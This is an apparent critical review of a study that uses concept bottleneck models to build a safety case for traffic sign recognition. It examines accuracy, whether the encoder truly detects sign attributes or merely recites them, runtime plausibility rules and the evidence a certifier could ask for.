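The construction symbol appears on only one of the 43 signs, so "construction site" and "roadwork sign" label exactly the same training pictures, and the requirement for the symbol almost repeats the requirement for the sign. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* avoids such duplicates by choosing only concepts that help explain at least two classes. Applying that rule here would remove the one concept that distinguishes a roadwork sign from a yield sign.

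### The model and its accuracy

The study uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of photographs taken in varied light, with some signs partly hidden or damaged. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the encoder first, rounded its scores at 0.5 to avoid leakage, and trained the label predictor on the rounded scores. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the encoder's architecture. They repeated the experiment 50 times from different random starting values.

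| Measure | CBM, mean | CBM, best | Ordinary network, mean | Ordinary network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 98.15% | 99.06% | 99.55% |
| Precision, averaged over signs | 96.70% | 97.42% | 98.66% | 99.25% |
| Recall, averaged over signs | 95.72% | 97.56% | 98.63% | 99.29% |

The CBM misread 2.66% of the signs, nearly three times the ordinary network's 0.94%. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call the average drop in accuracy relatively minor, but the increase in errors is large. On roadwork signs, the CBM's recall was about two percentage points lower on average.

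The best CBM missed only one roadwork sign, and the study suggests that careful selection could close most of the gap. But the best of the 50 runs was identified using the same test pictures that produced its score, so that score is probably somewhat too high. A developer who chose a model this way would need new pictures to measure its performance.

The study attributes the loss partly to rounding but doesn't test a version that keeps the soft scores. Heidemann and colleagues compared rounded and soft scores on the same signs, using a different encoder. With a label predictor that picks the sign whose list of concepts is closest to the scores, accuracy was 96.01% with rounded scores and 97.66% with soft ones. With a decision tree, it was 96.27% with rounded scores and 96.10% with soft ones. Rounding can therefore reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the label predictor.

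### The concept-label matrix

Costa de Araujo and colleagues examined whether the model's answers agree with its concepts, a property they call internal coherence. They sorted the test images by whether the model got the label right and whether it got all 43 concepts right.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

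They regard the model as coherent because most pictures are in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The zero means that the model never misread a sign whose concepts it had right. But all signs of the same type, such as stop signs, give the label predictor the same 43 ones and zeros when their concepts are right, so the 12,288 pictures with correct concepts contain at most 43 different inputs. The zero therefore shows that the label predictor has learned a table with 43 rows, which anyone could check without photographs.

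Costa de Araujo and colleagues worry about the 57 pictures in the top-right cell because they think many such cases would make the explanations less trustworthy. They also say the cell shows how much the model relies on its concepts. That can't be right for a strict bottleneck, because its label predictor has no other input. The pictures show that the predictor can still get the label right when some concepts are wrong, which developers would normally want.

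### A model that recites

The matrix can't rule out a much less welcome explanation of the results. The researchers assigned concepts to each type of sign, as Koh and colleagues did with bird species, so an encoder could recognise the whole sign first and then recite its attributes. Write h(x) for the sign that such an encoder recognises and a for the table that lists each sign's attributes. The label predictor f then only has to reverse the table:

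f(a(h(x))) = h(x).

This model is an ordinary classifier with a detour through a list of words. If it recognises the sign correctly, all the concepts and the label are right. If it takes one sign for another, it recites the wrong list and gives the wrong label. With the same accuracy as the model in the study, its matrix would be:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
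| Label right | 12,345 | 0 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The two matrices differ on 57 of 12,630 pictures. By the study's measure, the reciting model would be perfectly coherent, and it would also pass the four concept requirements if it recognised roadwork signs well enough. The 57 pictures that worried the researchers are the best evidence in the matrix that their encoder does something other than recite.

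Signs are a fairer test than birds in one respect, because two stop signs have the same shape and colours. Detecting a red border, which many signs share, may also be easier for an encoder than memorising 43 lists. Nobody has tested which the encoder does, but the study's four published examples give some clues.

| True sign | Model's answer | Concepts the encoder reported | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
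| Roadwork | Yield | White, red border, triangle | 1 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | White, red border, round, 0, 8, diagonal stripes | 1 |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | Blue, round, arrow to lower right | 7 |
| Priority road | No entry | None | 3 |

The third picture is badly degraded, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues comment that the model recognised none of the concepts in it. Instead, the model reported a complete description of a different sign. Suppose an encoder picked one main colour, one shape, at most one border colour and at most one symbol at random. Of the 4 · 4 · 3 · 26 = 1,248 possible results, at most 34 (less than 3%) describe a real sign without digits. One picture proves little, particularly one chosen as an extreme case, but this is the kind of mistake a reciting encoder would make.

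The "end of 80 km/h limit" example is harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that the dark background caused the encoder to report a red border. But merging the lists for "80 km/h limit" and "end of 80 km/h limit" gives exactly the reported list, so an encoder that recognises whole signs might also report it if it couldn't distinguish the two. The last example fits recital least well, since no sign has an empty list.

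Developers could learn more from the 285 misread signs, without taking new photographs, by counting how many of the reported concept lists exactly match a different sign. They would leave out pairs of signs that differ by only one or two concepts, because a simple slip could produce a match. A high share of exact matches among the rest would suggest recital.

A stronger test uses signs that don't exist. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes 7,227 generated pictures that recombine shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular 100 km/h sign. According to the paper, "octagonal" and "STOP" can't be told apart on realistic pictures, because only the stop sign has either attribute. An encoder that detects attributes should report "STOP" on the blue diamond but not "octagonal". An encoder that recites a memorised list for each sign would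 probably report the whole list for some familiar sign.

The set may contain as few as 15 pictures of a symbol, so even with no errors on those 15, the true error rate for that symbol could be as high as about 18%. Generated pictures, like edited ones, need a control, which here would be generated versions of real signs.

### Rules for the car on the road

The concept layer also lets the car check its classifier while driving. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five rules for the encoder's output: it should contain exactly one main colour, exactly one shape, at most one border colour, at most three digits and at most three symbols. If the output breaks a rule, the system can flag the answer as unreliable.

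Of the four examples, the rules flag only the priority road sign, for which the encoder detected no concepts. They pass the missed roadwork sign, the error the safety case is meant to prevent. The rules allow about 11.7 million combinations of the concepts in Heidemann and colleagues' list, of which 43 describe a sign.

A stricter rule would accept only those 43. It would flag the end of the 80 limit as well as the priority road. The missed roadwork sign and the ice warning would still pass, because "white, red border, triangle" correctly describes a yield sign. The stricter rule would also reject the 57 correct answers that had a wrong concept, about one in 217.

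False alarms matter because a car that keeps rejecting correct classifications is not much use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by how much safety they add and counts needless interventions as a loss of availability. The traffic sign study gives an example of an error that its rules catch, but does not report how many errors they catch or how many false alarms they raise.

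Heidemann and colleagues found a weakness in the list of concepts before they trained any encoder. The yield sign differed from most triangular warning signs by a single concept, because "triangular" didn't distinguish between triangles that point up and triangles that point down. They replaced it with a separate concept for each direction, which increased the difference to three concepts. When they then flipped up to 5% of the true concept values at random, the accuracy for yield signs fell much less than it had with the original list.

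With the new list, an encoder that misses the construction symbol reports a white, upward triangle with a red border. No sign fits that description, so the stricter rule would catch the error. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025), a talk on safe AI, shows a further step in which the classifier falls back on a general answer, "attention sign", and reports that it didn't detect the symbol. The driver would at least get a warning. Neither measure helps if the encoder misclassifies the sign as a yield sign and derives the attributes from that class, because it would then report a downward triangle too.

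Trapp also proposes a "safe octagon", which checks for the octagonal shape with both a learned detector and a classical computer vision method. If the classical method works from the geometry of the outline, it doesn't learn from class labels, so it can't infer the octagon from the sign's class. This makes it a useful check when the two detectors disagree, though it is much easier to build for an octagon than for a picture of a construction site.

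### How wrong is wrong?

Costa de Araujo and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the number of concepts the encoder got wrong, to measure how severe an error is. If c holds the true concepts and c′ the reported ones, the distance is

h(c, c′) = Σᵢ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|.

The ice warning has a distance of 7, and the picture's poor quality may be the cause. Sorting errors by distance is a quick way to find pictures where the encoder failed badly. It works only in testing, because a car on the road has no access to the true concepts.

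The distance is much weaker as a measure of danger because it counts every concept equally. The missed roadwork sign has a distance of 1, the smallest an error can have. The concept lists for 20 and 120 km/h differ only in the digit 1, so confusing them also gives a distance of 1, but a car that accelerates to 120 in a 20 zone could kill someone. Confusing "pedestrians" with "children crossing" has the same distance, and Heidemann and colleagues think that error is unlikely to affect safety. Developers could instead rate the danger of each pair of true and predicted signs by what the car would do, which doesn't require concepts.

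### Checking the label predictor

The label predictor in the study has two hidden layers with 64 units each, so nobody can read its rules from the weights. As with the knee concepts, a certifier can test every combination of concept values. At a billion combinations a second, a computer could check all 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) in about two and a half hours, and the 11.7 million that the runtime rules allow in a fraction of a second. She could establish, for example, whether the predictor ever outputs "yield" when the encoder has marked the construction symbol as present.

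Heidemann and colleagues' rule of choosing the closest list is simpler still. It has no weights to train, and a person can work out its answer by hand. Their encoder uses a separate network for each concept, so developers can repair one without changing the others. When Heidemann and colleagues added pictures of foreign signs to the training data for four weak concepts, the balanced accuracy for the "attention" symbol rose from about 91% to 96%. Foreign signs may also make recital harder if they show a familiar symbol on an unfamiliar background.

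### Successors

Later publications have mostly extended the idea without testing the encoder. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2025) summarised the study in an extended abstract with the same title. *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the project that funded the study, describes the model again, with the Hamming distance and two of the examples, but reports no new test of whether the encoder detects the concepts it names.

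Costa de Araujo and colleagues warned that their approach might not transfer to pedestrians, whose features are harder to define than a sign's. Feifel tries to detect pedestrians using body parts as concepts, training on labelled computer-generated pictures and unlabelled real ones. He argues that this structure provides evidence for a safety argument, and proposes "assurance metrics" to measure it. Trapp instead has a person detector make the decision and separate body-part detectors check it. For signs, this arrangement would let developers keep the more accurate ordinary network and still compare its answers with the concepts.

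### Which parts need faithful concepts

Much of what the bottleneck adds to the safety case would still be useful even if the encoder inferred the attributes from the sign's class instead of detecting each one. The list of attributes improves the written specification, and it exposed the problem with yield signs before anyone had trained a network. A runtime rule is useful if it catches enough errors with few false alarms, whatever triggers it. Failure analysis can start from a misleading hint, as long as somebody then checks it against new pictures.

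| Goal in the safety case | What the bottleneck adds | Would it survive a reciting encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of each sign by its attributes | Yes |
| Design | A middle layer that people can read | No; the layer would show a list of attributes, not what the encoder detected |
| Test results | Minimum recall for each concept | Only as a second measure of how well the model recognises signs |
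| Operation | Rules that flag implausible combinations | Yes, though it would break fewer rules |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues make the stronger claim that developers can map each step of the model's reasoning back to the defined concepts, which they say makes the safety argument more robust. This holds for the steps from the concept scores to the label, but the scores themselves depend on an encoder that they concede is still a black box. They also list correlated concepts as a threat to their results.

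The difference would matter when the car encounters an unfamiliar sign. Suppose a road authority puts up roadwork signs with a yellow background, but the training data contain only white ones. An encoder that detects attributes should still find the triangle, the red border and the construction symbol, and a certifier could check in advance that the label predictor outputs "roadwork" for that combination. If the encoder instead outputs memorized attributes for each known sign, the concept results on white signs don't help predict its output for a yellow one.

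A certifier who received this safety case could reasonably ask for the following:

- **Results from one frozen model.** The study reports averages over 50 runs and a best run with 98.15% accuracy, while the matrix comes from a model with 97.74%. The car will contain only one of them.
- **Enough roadwork signs.** To show a recall above 99% with 95% confidence, the model needs about 300 independent pictures without a miss, or about 470 with one. Several photographs of the same sign don't count as independent.
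- **Precision for each concept**, measured on all kinds of sign.
- **Signs with unusual combinations of attributes**, with generated versions of real signs as a control.
- **Partly covered signs**, with labels for what is visible in each photograph.
- **The reported concept lists for all misread signs**, with a count of those that match another sign exactly.
- **A complete check of the label predictor** on every combination that the runtime rules let through.
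- **The rules' catch rate and false alarms on recorded drives**, with separate figures for missed roadwork signs.
- **The same tests on the ordinary network**, as far as they apply, with a reason for accepting nearly three times as many errors.
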